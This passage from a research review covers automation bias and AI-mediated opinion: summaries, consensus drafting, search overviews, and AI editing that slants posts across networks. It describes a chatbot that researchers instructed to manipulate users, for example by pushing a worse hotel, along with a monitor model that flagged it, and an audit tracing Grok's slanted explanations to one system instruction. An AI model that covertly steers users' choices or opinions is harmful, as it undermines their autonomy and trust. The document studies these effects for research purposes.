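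Sixteen master's students in groups of four discussed two climate policies, each with a different AI facilitator. With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy at the start. With the other AI, most groups became more moderate. Participants reported that they gained more information and understood opposing reasons better with this second AI, but they rated the consensus-seeking AI as better at finding common ground.

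Two groups out of four is what a coin toss would give, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Every discussion included an AI, so the study can't rule out that the two groups would have moved the same way without one. An AI that argues against whatever a group believes also influences the group. It can correct an omission by bringing up the resident who needs a car at the door, but it can also create a false balance by giving a view held by 2% of the public as much time as one held by half.

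### Finding agreement or writing it

Some researchers distinguish between a machine that finds agreement in what people have written and one that writes the agreement for them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) come close to this view in *Position*, where they want AI to prompt reflection, summarise and cluster contributions, and moderate discussions, but not to generate conclusions for participants. They argue that citizens gain from deliberation by justifying their views to one another and reconsidering them, which a machine cannot do for them.

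Pol.is, one of the platforms they cite, lets people submit short statements and vote on other people's. Software then groups participants by how they voted, and can pick out statements that different groups support. Suppose 240 residents favour the closure and 60 oppose it, and all of them vote on two statements by their neighbours:

| Statement | Supporters who agree | Opponents who agree | All who agree |
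|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the street to cars" | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| "People who can't walk far should keep access by car" | 75% | 90% | 78% |

The two statements tie on a simple count. The second is far ahead, at 75% to 10%, when they are ranked by support in the less enthusiastic group. The need for car access then appears as common ground, even if only forty residents raised it themselves.

This method makes the result easy to check, because residents wrote the statements and anyone who doubts that their neighbours agree can look at the votes. Checking a machine-drafted statement properly would mean comparing it with everyone's paragraphs. That is possible with five people but takes days with 300, so most readers would have to trust the machine. A resident who votes for a neighbour's sentence may still be conforming, but she is not deferring to a machine's wording.

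Defenders of drafting reasonably reply that someone still has to turn a list of popular sentences into a recommendation. The Habermas Machine produced a statement in seconds, whereas human mediators needed several minutes even for a small group. Human drafters also bring their own opinions, and outside raters thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to reflect the writer's own view. Drafting can include minorities too, since the revised statements gave them more weight than their share of the group. It can also produce a compromise that nobody had thought of, whereas voting on residents' statements cannot lead to permits if no resident proposes them.

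Using a machine to find agreement also gives it considerable power, because it selects which statements each person sees and sets the boundaries between clusters of opinion. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that models often underrepresent minority views when they summarise, and a summary of 300 contributions is itself machine-written. The Habermas Machine lets people vote on its drafts and criticise them, so the two approaches differ mainly in who writes the options.

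The council could use both methods for the street closure. Residents would first write and vote on statements. The model would then draft a recommendation from the statements with support on both sides, and the votes for each point would be printed beside it. If the draft left out access by car, the page would still show that 90% of opponents and 75% of supporters had voted for it. Tessler and colleagues have not tested the method on groups of that size; their largest had five people writing opinions. A bland statement that offends nobody also becomes more tempting as more people have to approve it.

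## Observations of systems in use and models of effects at scale

Most people in the experiments described so far knew they were in a study, and little depended on their answers. Records of systems in use cover people with real stakes and years of experience, and can capture habits that take months to form. Suppose that for a year the council logs every summary the planner reads and every letter she opens. The log would show whether she opens fewer letters in December than in January, after months of finding few errors.

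But nobody would have chosen at random which files came with a summary. If she opens fewer letters in those files, it may be because her office mostly summarises routine cases. The log also would not show which summaries were wrong, or what she privately thought of them.

### A verdict after eighteen hours

The threads in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters can give one of four judgments: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, everyone is at fault, or nobody is. After eighteen hours, software adds up the votes for comments containing each judgment and displays the one with the most votes beside the thread's title. This verdict is a suggested consensus that software calculates from people's judgments.

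If people conformed to the verdict, the judgments in the comments should become more alike once it appears. Disagreement, measured as entropy on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same judgment) to 1 (the four judgments are equally common), stayed roughly level on average after the verdict.

This result is weaker than it looks. They recalculated the score for the whole thread so far as each comment arrived, so once a thread is long, even complete conformity among newcomers would barely change it. Suppose 400 people have given a judgment, 70% for the author and 30% against. If the next 50 all side with the majority, its share rises only to 73%, and the score falls from 0.44 to 0.42.

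The researchers also compared trends in the twelve hours before and after the verdict. Newcomers gave the majority judgment more often than people had just before the verdict when it concerned only the story's author, but less often when it concerned everyone in the story. (The paper lists "not at fault" in both categories, but the second listing is apparently a mistake for "nobody is at fault".) Whatever the verdict, a larger share of the later comments contained no judgment.

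Commenting does seem to change at eighteen hours. When the researchers repeated part of their analysis with false cut-offs at six and twelve hours, they found much smaller shifts. But at the real cut-off, people can see the majority judgment and their own judgments also stop counting towards it. Some commenters may leave out their judgments just because they know they no longer count.

The people commenting also change. Only 1% of users gave a new judgment after the verdict, so the comparison is almost entirely between different people. Suppose 80% of newcomers agree with the verdict, the same share as before, but see little point in repeating it and so post half as often as those who disagree. There would then be 40 supporting comments for every 20 opposing ones. The majority's share would fall from 80% to 67% without anyone changing their mind, which would look like a reaction against the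 majority.

The choice of threads could add to this effect, because the researchers excluded threads with fewer than 50 comments after the verdict. This may have removed many threads where people read the verdict, agreed and left. The researchers state that they are not estimating a causal effect, and mention self-selection and Reddit's ordering of comments as other possible explanations. A forum could test for influence by hiding the verdict in randomly chosen threads, much as Muchnik and colleagues gave false votes to randomly chosen comments, though the test would still measure only the opinions people express.

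### What people click when a search summary appears

Browsing records can show whether people look at the evidence behind a summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches that a panel of 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

| What the user did next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
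|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

According to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*, Google called the method flawed and the set of searches unrepresentative. Pew Research Center repeated the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, which is a definite weakness because Google may have shown something different in March. If such errors were random, however, they would make the difference look smaller than it is.

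A more serious problem is that Google adds summaries much more often for some kinds of search than for others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and for 53% of searches of ten or more words, compared with 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who asks when the clocks change needs a single line, and might not have clicked on anything even without a summary.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, fitted a statistical model to the same data, controlling for the length and wording of each search and for differences between users. The gaps in clicking and in ending the session remained, though the researchers say that observational data cannot show that the summaries caused them.

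Their coefficients also suggest that the gap in clicking is smaller for the kind of search that usually produces a summary. When a summary appears, the odds of clicking are roughly 50% lower for a very short search that is not a question, but only about 20% to 30% lower for a ten-word question with a noun and a verb. Some of the estimates behind the second figure are imprecise.

Fewer clicks can mean less checking, but they don't show that people adopted the summary. Someone who reads a summary, rejects it and closes the browser leaves the same record as someone who believes it. People can also check a summary without clicking, by reading the short extracts under the other results. Some clicks have nothing to do with checking, such as those of someone shopping for shoes.

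The 1% figure suggests that people catch few errors by opening the cited sources. If they are no more likely to check a wrong summary than a right one, they will open a source for only about one wrong summary in a hundred. They will check more of the wrong summaries if those tend to look suspicious, but many of the misleading summaries in the reading experiments would not have looked suspicious.

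*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a randomised experiment that The Washington Post ran on its live website with 37,561 readers in October and November 2024, before it launched an AI search feature. The site showed 10,922 of them an AI answer citing up to five articles above the search results, and showed the other 26,639 only the results.

The share of readers who got the AI answers varied by day, and the two groups behaved slightly differently before their first search. Adjusting for those differences barely changed the estimates. The paper reports that AI search diversified collective attention and raised shared information consumption. These results cover what people read, so a newspaper would have to survey its readers to learn what they came to believe.

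### Hotline staff and a faulty risk score

A software fault can act as a natural experiment with planted errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a program condensed hundreds of data points about each family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The program labelled an investigation "mandatory" if the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

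Some of the program's inputs were wrong, so it displayed scores that were too high for some families and too low for others. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

Hotline staff investigated 66% of the cases that the program labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. That 57% is close to the 65% of wrong outputs that participants followed in Skitka's flight simulation, so the hotline is a less clear counter-example to automation bias than the paper suggests.

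But staff might have investigated most of these families without the label. They investigated about 45% of all calls. The displayed scores were usually close to the correct ones, so the wrongly labelled families probably included many at fairly high risk. Staff also had an institutional reason to follow the label, since declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval.

The results for scores that were too low are more impressive. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. If a family should have had the mandatory label, staff were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was far too low as when it was correct. Staff seem to have made few of the omission errors that were common among Skitka's students.

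A likely reason is that staff still had evidence besides the score. They had to take the call, could open the family's records, and had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined after the program was introduced would do as well. A planner who reads a summary instead of the letters has no independent view of the case.

The comparison counts a score as wrong if it differs from the recalculated score, but the records behind the recalculated score had sometimes changed since the call, for example in whom they identified as the perpetrator. An investigation could itself have added information that raised the recalculated score. The original scores would then look too low for families that staff chose to investigate, and staff would look more perceptive than they were. The researchers think these changes mattered less than the fault.

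The outcomes of the investigations offer some support for their view. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with 15% of other investigated families in that range. Staff had apparently recognised a real need for help, but the families they decided not to investigate can't be checked in this way.

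The decisions date from 2016 and 2017, and the aid produced a score without any explanation. The researchers suggest that if the program had also displayed the data behind the score, staff might have noticed the fault, or might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. A machine-written case summary also carries the risk that staff will stop opening the records, because a fluent page about the family may seem to contain all the facts. Staff who distrust a score of 6 have to look for the facts elsewhere.

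### How AI editing changes posts

The evidence so far concerns people who use an aid themselves. An aid that edits what some people write could also affect others who never use it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) combines measurements of such editing with a mathematical model of how its effects spread. The paper is an extended version of one accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

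Researchers gave nine language models arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics and asked for a new or improved post that preserved the writer's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored the original and the new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the difference counted as the model's bias. The main analysis left out new versions that contradicted the original, since few people would publish those.

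The models tended to shift posts in consistent directions. For example, when Google's Gemma 3 improved existing posts, it made them more supportive of feminism and abortion rights but less supportive of atheism. A model's stated opinion correlated only moderately with its bias (0.41), and on atheism the two were opposed, so asking a model for its opinion would not reliably show how it edits.

The scores measure how confident the classifiers are that a text is in favour, so they can rise when the writing is clearer even if the opinion is no stronger. Greater clarity should raise the scores of favourable posts and lower those of hostile ones, so its effects should mostly cancel out. But if the classifiers score a cheerful, polished style as support, some of the measured bias is an artefact. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may be inaccurate and recommend repeating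 the work with human participants.

The slant can also depend on a single instruction. The social network X has a button that prompts the language model Grok to explain a post. The researchers reproduced this feature from its published instructions and applied it to 78 posts about abortion, half on each side. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, most statements agreed with the post and 4% opposed it.

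The audit traced the imbalance to a guideline that called for "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, neither of its two measures showed statistically significant bias. The posts were from 2016 and covered one topic, and nobody tested whether Grok's explanations changed readers' opinions. Still, the audit shows how easily a platform could tilt explanations for all its users at once, whether or not it meant to.

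### From one post to a network

The model of how opinions spread builds on one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, people combine their initial view with the opinions they see in other people's posts. The new model adds an AI that changes the posts before anyone reads them.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a small change can grow. Suppose everyone is equally influential and gives a weight of 0.2 to their own starting view and 0.8 to other people's posts. If the average opinion starts at 0.40 on the scale from 0 to 1, it stays there without editing.

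Now suppose an editing tool adds 0.05 to every post. People read posts that average 0.45, so their own average becomes 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.44. They write new posts from that position, the tool raises them to 0.49, and the average opinion rises to 0.472. After ten rounds it is about 0.58. It stops at the equilibrium, the point where another round changes nothing:

average = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × (average + 0.05)

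The solution is 0.60. Shifting each post by 0.05 has moved the average opinion by 0.20, so a population that leaned against the proposal now leans in favour.

A constant shift cannot be quite right, because it would eventually push some posts off the end of the scale. Tsirtsis and colleagues instead assume, in the part of the model they solve exactly, that the AI pulls each post part of the way towards a fixed point. The pull weakens as opinion approaches that point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final change in the average is

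final shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × first shift

Here λ is the weight people give to their own starting view, m is the share of the original opinion that survives editing, and the first shift is the average change that editing makes to people's starting opinions. The simplified example is the limiting case where m is 1. If m is 0.9 and the fixed point is 0.9, the first shift is still 0.05, but the final shift is 0.14 rather than 0.20.

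The weight people give to their own starting view matters much more:

| Weight on own starting view | Final shift if editing always adds 0.05 | Final shift if the pull weakens (m = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If people give at least half the weight to their own starting view, the network does not amplify the bias. The typical weight of advice in experiments, about 0.3, corresponds to the last row. The comparison is loose because advice in these experiments usually comes once, from one source, and concerns a fact. But it gives no reason to treat 0.2 as the normal value.

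Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated opinions on real networks, including part of Twitter with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They used the editing effect they had measured in Gemma 3 and assumed that some users passed every post through the model. When 60% of users did this, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial shift across the populations they tried. The shift was smaller when people were more stubborn.

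### Assumptions without field support

These simulations use real network links, but the opinions and the rules for changing them were not observed. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments and real-world data that support the Friedkin–Johnsen model of how people influence one another, but they have no field measurements of what happens when an AI edits the messages. They call for a large study on a real platform.

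Their model assumes that readers take an edited post at face value. Readers might instead discount posts that sound machine-polished, which would shrink the shift at every step. Röttger and colleagues' raters saw AI-assisted writers as more extreme, by about the 0.05 in the example. But the network model requires a bias that is mostly in one direction, and greater extremity pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so much of it would cancel out in the average.

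The main simulations also assume that users of the tool accept its edit every time. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study left most drafts unchanged, which makes this assumption more plausible, but they were given a draft whether or not they wanted one. On a real platform, people can ignore the tool and companies can remove it. LinkedIn withdrew its tool for improving posts in 2026, after more than two years.

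Another doubtful assumption is that people keep reading the same accounts with the same attention. Someone whose friends all seem to be moving away from her views may stop following them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) points out that earlier work leaves open how AI-altered messages affect who interacts with whom. If edited posts seem friendlier, people might stay in touch with opponents they would otherwise drop, and any slant in the edits could then reach more of the network.

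A platform could test the model by offering the editing tool in some randomly chosen communities and not in others, then surveying members privately a few months later. Assigning the tool to individual users would be less informative, because people without it would still read the edited posts of those who had it.

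## Tests of interface designs

A council that keeps its summarising software can still change how the software shows a summary to the planner. It could hide the summary until she has read some of the letters herself, or link each sentence to the letters it is based on. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly with advice on questions that have a right answer. A change that prevents one kind of error can easily cause another.

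### What a design has to achieve

An interface design should lead people to follow fewer wrong suggestions without rejecting more right ones, and the errors it prevents should matter more than the extra time it takes. Lower overreliance alone is not enough, because a design that made people reject all advice would cut overreliance to zero.

The planner with 100 building applications followed 83 of the aid's 85 right answers and 12 of its 15 wrong ones, and scored 86%. Suppose that with a new screen she follows only 8 of the wrong answers, but rejects 6 right ones instead of 2. Her overreliance falls from 80% to 53%, which an abstract could present as an improvement, but she still scores 86%.

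Suppose the screen adds two minutes to each of 100 applications, and she catches four more wrong answers without rejecting any more right ones. If each undetected error leads to three hours of rework, she spends 200 minutes to save 720. If the aid were wrong only three times in a hundred, she would catch 0.8 more errors on average at the same rate of improvement. That would save 144 minutes, less than the 200 the screen adds.

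Results so far are mixed. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis count seven with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Most of these experiments had people answer before they saw the advice, so researchers were usually adding their intervention to a procedure that already made people think first. This may have left less room for improvement.

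### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Clinicians have used such steps for years, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

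The researchers tried three forcing designs. In one, people answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the last, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation right away, or had no AI help.

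With a forcing step, people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw it at once. The table gives the share of ingredients they identified correctly. The figures for meals where the AI was right follow from the other two columns:

| Design | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
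| Forcing step | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. The 5-point loss could be due to chance, because the averages behind it have standard errors of two or three points. If the loss is real, and people responded the same way to a more accurate aid, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any aid that is right more than about 79% of the time. It might still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

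Even with forcing, when the AI was wrong, people did much worse than those who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait.

According to the abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The group averages only partly support this. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not trust them significantly less, want to use them significantly less often, or find the task more difficult. People who liked or trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong, which is better evidence for a trade-off. That may reflect the people more than the designs, since someone inclined to trust the AI will both rate it highly and follow its mistakes.

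Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which they measured with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, people high in need for cognition got the complete answer (both the ingredient and its replacement) right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For people low in it, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups became significantly better at picking out the ingredient, by 21 and 17 points respectively, so the benefit was clearly unequal only when the harder choice of a replacement counted too.

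Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was most marked among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason for the contrast is that someone who pauses over a photo can see the rice on the plate, whereas a patient's file may not contain enough evidence to judge whether he will become violent, however long someone thinks about it.

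Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps, which are meant to make people think about an AI's output before judging it, on writing tasks such as analysing product reviews and condensing a news article. For each of five tasks, 214 participants saw a plan written by GPT-4o and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group then had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed, and a third did both exercises. A control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as overreliance.

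The researchers conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it accepted significantly fewer flawed plans than people who imagined a failed step, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. This comparison therefore doesn't show that either exercise works better than none. The control group also had to think fairly hard, because everyone rated the draft twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback.

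A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. In it, the question about assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no exercise. Open-minded thinkers also appear to do worse in this analysis, and people appear to do better on the tasks with planted errors, although the raw figures show them doing worse on those. All three results would make sense if the analysis had accidentally predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate, in which case the question about assumptions would have helped. Until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

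Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people do some of the tasks while thinking aloud. Seven of them looked at the source material only after seeing the AI's plan and draft, but the exercises often led people to return to the sources. That would help the planner, because both errors came from relying on the page instead of the letters.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments on whether explanations help people spot an AI's bad advice. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the team's accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't evaluate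 its content.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their cost-benefit account in five studies with 731 participants. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. The tasks were mazes. Finding the way through a large maze means trying many dead ends, but checking a route that is already drawn only means following it to see whether it crosses a wall.

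Quick checks can be worth making even when errors are unlikely. By the earlier arithmetic, a 20-minute check that could prevent three hours of rework is worthwhile only if the probability of an error is above 11%. An explanation that cuts the check to two minutes lowers the threshold to about 1%. An explanation that takes 20 minutes to follow leaves the threshold at 11% and may still make the advice look more authoritative.

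Some designs withhold part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. In an experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people who saw partial solutions relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw complete solutions relied on them least. This suggests that the benefit depends more on how easily people can check the answer than on making them think, since partial solutions should otherwise have worked better.

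Explanations may also help and harm at the same time. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people use advice from an AI to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The AI was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of the data to make it produce clear mistakes.

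People who saw the explanations found the AI more transparent. In the study's statistical model, perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (a coefficient of −0.26). But it was also associated with more trust in the AI and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the outcome, both of which were associated with more of these switches. These two indirect associations totaled +0.43, making the net association +0.17.

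Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency promotes overreliance more readily than it helps people correct their own mistakes. But the net association between perceived transparency and switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one was also +0.17. People who found the AI transparent seem to have switched to its answer more often, whether it was right or wrong.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the experiment's design suggests. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a survey after the last car. Someone who had followed the AI several times might then have reported trusting it to make sense of their own behaviour. The explanations also had only a modest effect on perceived transparency (0.19). Multiplying this by 0.17 gives a very small effect on bad switches by this route, about 0.03.

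### Confidence displays and links to sources

A confidence display can show people where to look for errors if the figure varies between cases and tracks the aid's accuracy. Suppose the aid for building applications displays 85% beside every answer. The figure is correct, but it doesn't help the planner decide which answers to check. If the aid instead accurately displays 95% for 70 applications and 62% for the other 30, those 30 contain about 11 of its 15 mistakes. At 20 minutes each, checking the 30 takes her ten hours, while checking all 100 would take 33.

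Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the claim that automation bias tends to increase when users are not told how confident the aid is in each case. But in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, members of the comparison group who saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure did not perform significantly differently from people who saw only the explanation.

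Doubt expressed in words may be easier to act on. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were more accurate. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. As with percentages, this helps only if the doubt is attached to the answers that are more likely to be wrong, since people would learn to ignore hedging if it appeared in every answer.

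Some evidence also supports linking to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal's experiments. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

Participants in an experiment are probably more likely to open a source than people searching at home, who rarely did so in Pew Research Center's browsing data. For people who never click, a row of links could make the answer look well supported, much as an unread explanation could. The time needed to check a source probably matters too. Checking a link that opens a letter at the relevant sentence takes seconds, but checking a fifty-page report might take as long as the original task.

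### Warnings at the right moment

Telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its influence in the co-writing experiments. A warning about a specific message may work better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that followed hidden instructions to manipulate them at ten points. For example, it recommended one hotel as "a boutique gem" although the alternative was cheaper and better rated. A separate model monitored the conversation. In two of the five groups, when this model detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and a prompt named the suspected problem.

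Without any intervention, people went along with the manipulation 71.7% of the time. The figure fell to 53.7% for people who could dismiss the dog's warning. Those who had to type a reply before continuing complied 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either group. Briefing people on manipulation before they started did not help significantly either. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the briefing or the typed reply.

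The warnings changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Across all five groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although they could do so at any time. The awareness of manipulation that participants reported afterwards did not differ significantly between groups.

A fall in compliance shows better judgment only if people still accept right suggestions. The chatbot gave ordinary help between the manipulative messages, and if the dog made people decline that help too, it made them more suspicious but no more discerning. Some of the manipulation also wasn't clearly harmful. At two points the chatbot complimented the user before making a suggestion, and a flattered traveller may still end up at a good restaurant.

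The effect might also wear off. A dog that barks ten times in an hour is still novel, but it would lose that novelty after a month in an office. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people got used to repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings changed in appearance.

### Displays of disagreement and reflection machines

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two designs on theoretical grounds, without testing either. One, from a framework by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, builds "defeaters" (reasons to doubt an aid's answer) into the system. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the answer. For the planner, this could be a note that the software failed to read 25 handwritten letters. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different answer. The screen could show the shopkeepers' letter opposing the closure beside the sentence that counts them as supporters.

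A rebutting defeater makes checking very easy, which is a good reason to expect it to work. But the software has to find the contrary evidence, and if it misread the shopkeepers' letter while writing the summary, it may misread it again. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many defeaters could overwhelm people or become a formality they click past. Related research has examined automatic monitors that check claims as people encounter them. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, one controlled evaluation found that such monitoring could improve people's judgment of what was true without measurably increasing mental load. But a monitor that made mistakes could also steer people away from accurate content.

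The other proposal is the reflection machine, a system that questions the user instead of giving answers. It might ask why the aid made a recommendation, what other interpretations are possible, or which facts about the case the user has overlooked. The philosophers concede that it would not suit decisions that people must make within seconds, and that a compulsory conversation could turn into rubber-stamping. To counter this, they suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the user has written.

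Proponents expect people to defer less to a reflection machine than to other automation, partly because it asks questions instead of presenting facts. The writing experiments give reason to doubt this, because people who rejected a suggestion often stayed on its topic, and a question can set a topic just as well. If the machine asks a planner, "Have you considered how vans will make deliveries?", she may spend the next ten minutes thinking about vans, even though the machine has asserted nothing.

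Researchers have tested some designs similar to a reflection machine. In an experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, an AI that presented its assessments as questions improved people's discernment more than one that gave causal explanations or no feedback at all. The neutral chatbot in Li and colleagues' study also questioned people without detectably steering their opinions, but it was not commenting on another machine's advice. To test an actual reflection machine, researchers would plant errors in an aid's advice and compare people who had to answer the machine's questions with people who only had the same extra time to think.

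### Applying the designs to summaries and group views

Nearly all of these tests used advice that was clearly right or wrong. To test a design on summaries, researchers can leave out a known fact, such as the forty residents who need a car at the door, and count how many readers notice the omission. A good design should also narrow the gap between readers of opposite summaries, such as those in Xu and colleagues' search-page experiment. Another group should read a faithful summary and take a knowledge test, since failing to learn from it is the equivalent of rejecting right advice. A design fails if it narrows the gap only because people stop reading summaries.

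For the planner, deciding first could mean reading a random sample of letters and noting the main concerns before the software shows her the summary. A sample of 20 out of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the forty residents. At two minutes a letter, the sample would take her 40 minutes to read, compared with ten hours for all 300. The method is less reliable for rarer concerns, because a problem that only six people raised would appear in about a third of such samples. But her notes don't depend on the software, so if they include a concern that the summary omits, she knows what to investigate.

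If each sentence in the summary linked to its sources, she could open the shopkeepers' letter and see that the summary had misreported it. But neither links nor confidence figures can draw her attention to the missing residents, because no sentence mentions them. The software could also list the letters that no sentence draws on. If the forty letters were on that list, she could read a few and see what they had in common. This would need its own test, since people might not read a long list.

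When software suggests a consensus, people can write down their own view and guess the group's before they see the software's percentage or draft. In experiments by Tessler and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues, participants wrote their own text first and then usually preferred the machine's. Writing their own answer first doesn't prevent people from adopting a machine's text, and sometimes they have good reason to.

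Writing down a first answer can also help people recognise where a later view came from. In the co-writing experiment on social media, some people apparently misremembered their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's. The planner's notes would show her that she hadn't thought of deliveries until she read the summary, even if they did nothing to change her decision.

Writing assistants can make suggestions before people have finished thinking, as happened to many of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed. An assistant could instead wait for a complete paragraph, or make suggestions only when asked. Buçinca and colleagues' results for delay and advice on request make both designs worth trying, but those results come from choices about food, and writers might ask for help at every sentence.

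Forcing steps could make private adoption worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people retained knowledge from an AI's recommendations only if they had actively considered them. That helps when the advice is good, but a planner who has to think hard about a slanted summary may make a better decision that day and still remember the slant for longer. Asking her to justify her acceptance in writing is riskier still because, according to self-perception theory, she will later infer her opinion from what she wrote. Asking her what the summary might have left out seems safer. To find out, researchers would have to record people's decisions at the time and survey their private opinions weeks later.

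### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations and to interpret and override its output. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on that output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

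These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software that condenses letters about a street closure probably falls outside both groups.

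Several experiments suggest that awareness may not be enough. The students in Skitka's experiment and the pilots in Mosier's knew how to check their aids but still mostly followed the wrong advice. Warnings about a slanted writing assistant did not reduce its influence, and the cartoon dog's warnings changed people's choices without measurably raising their awareness.

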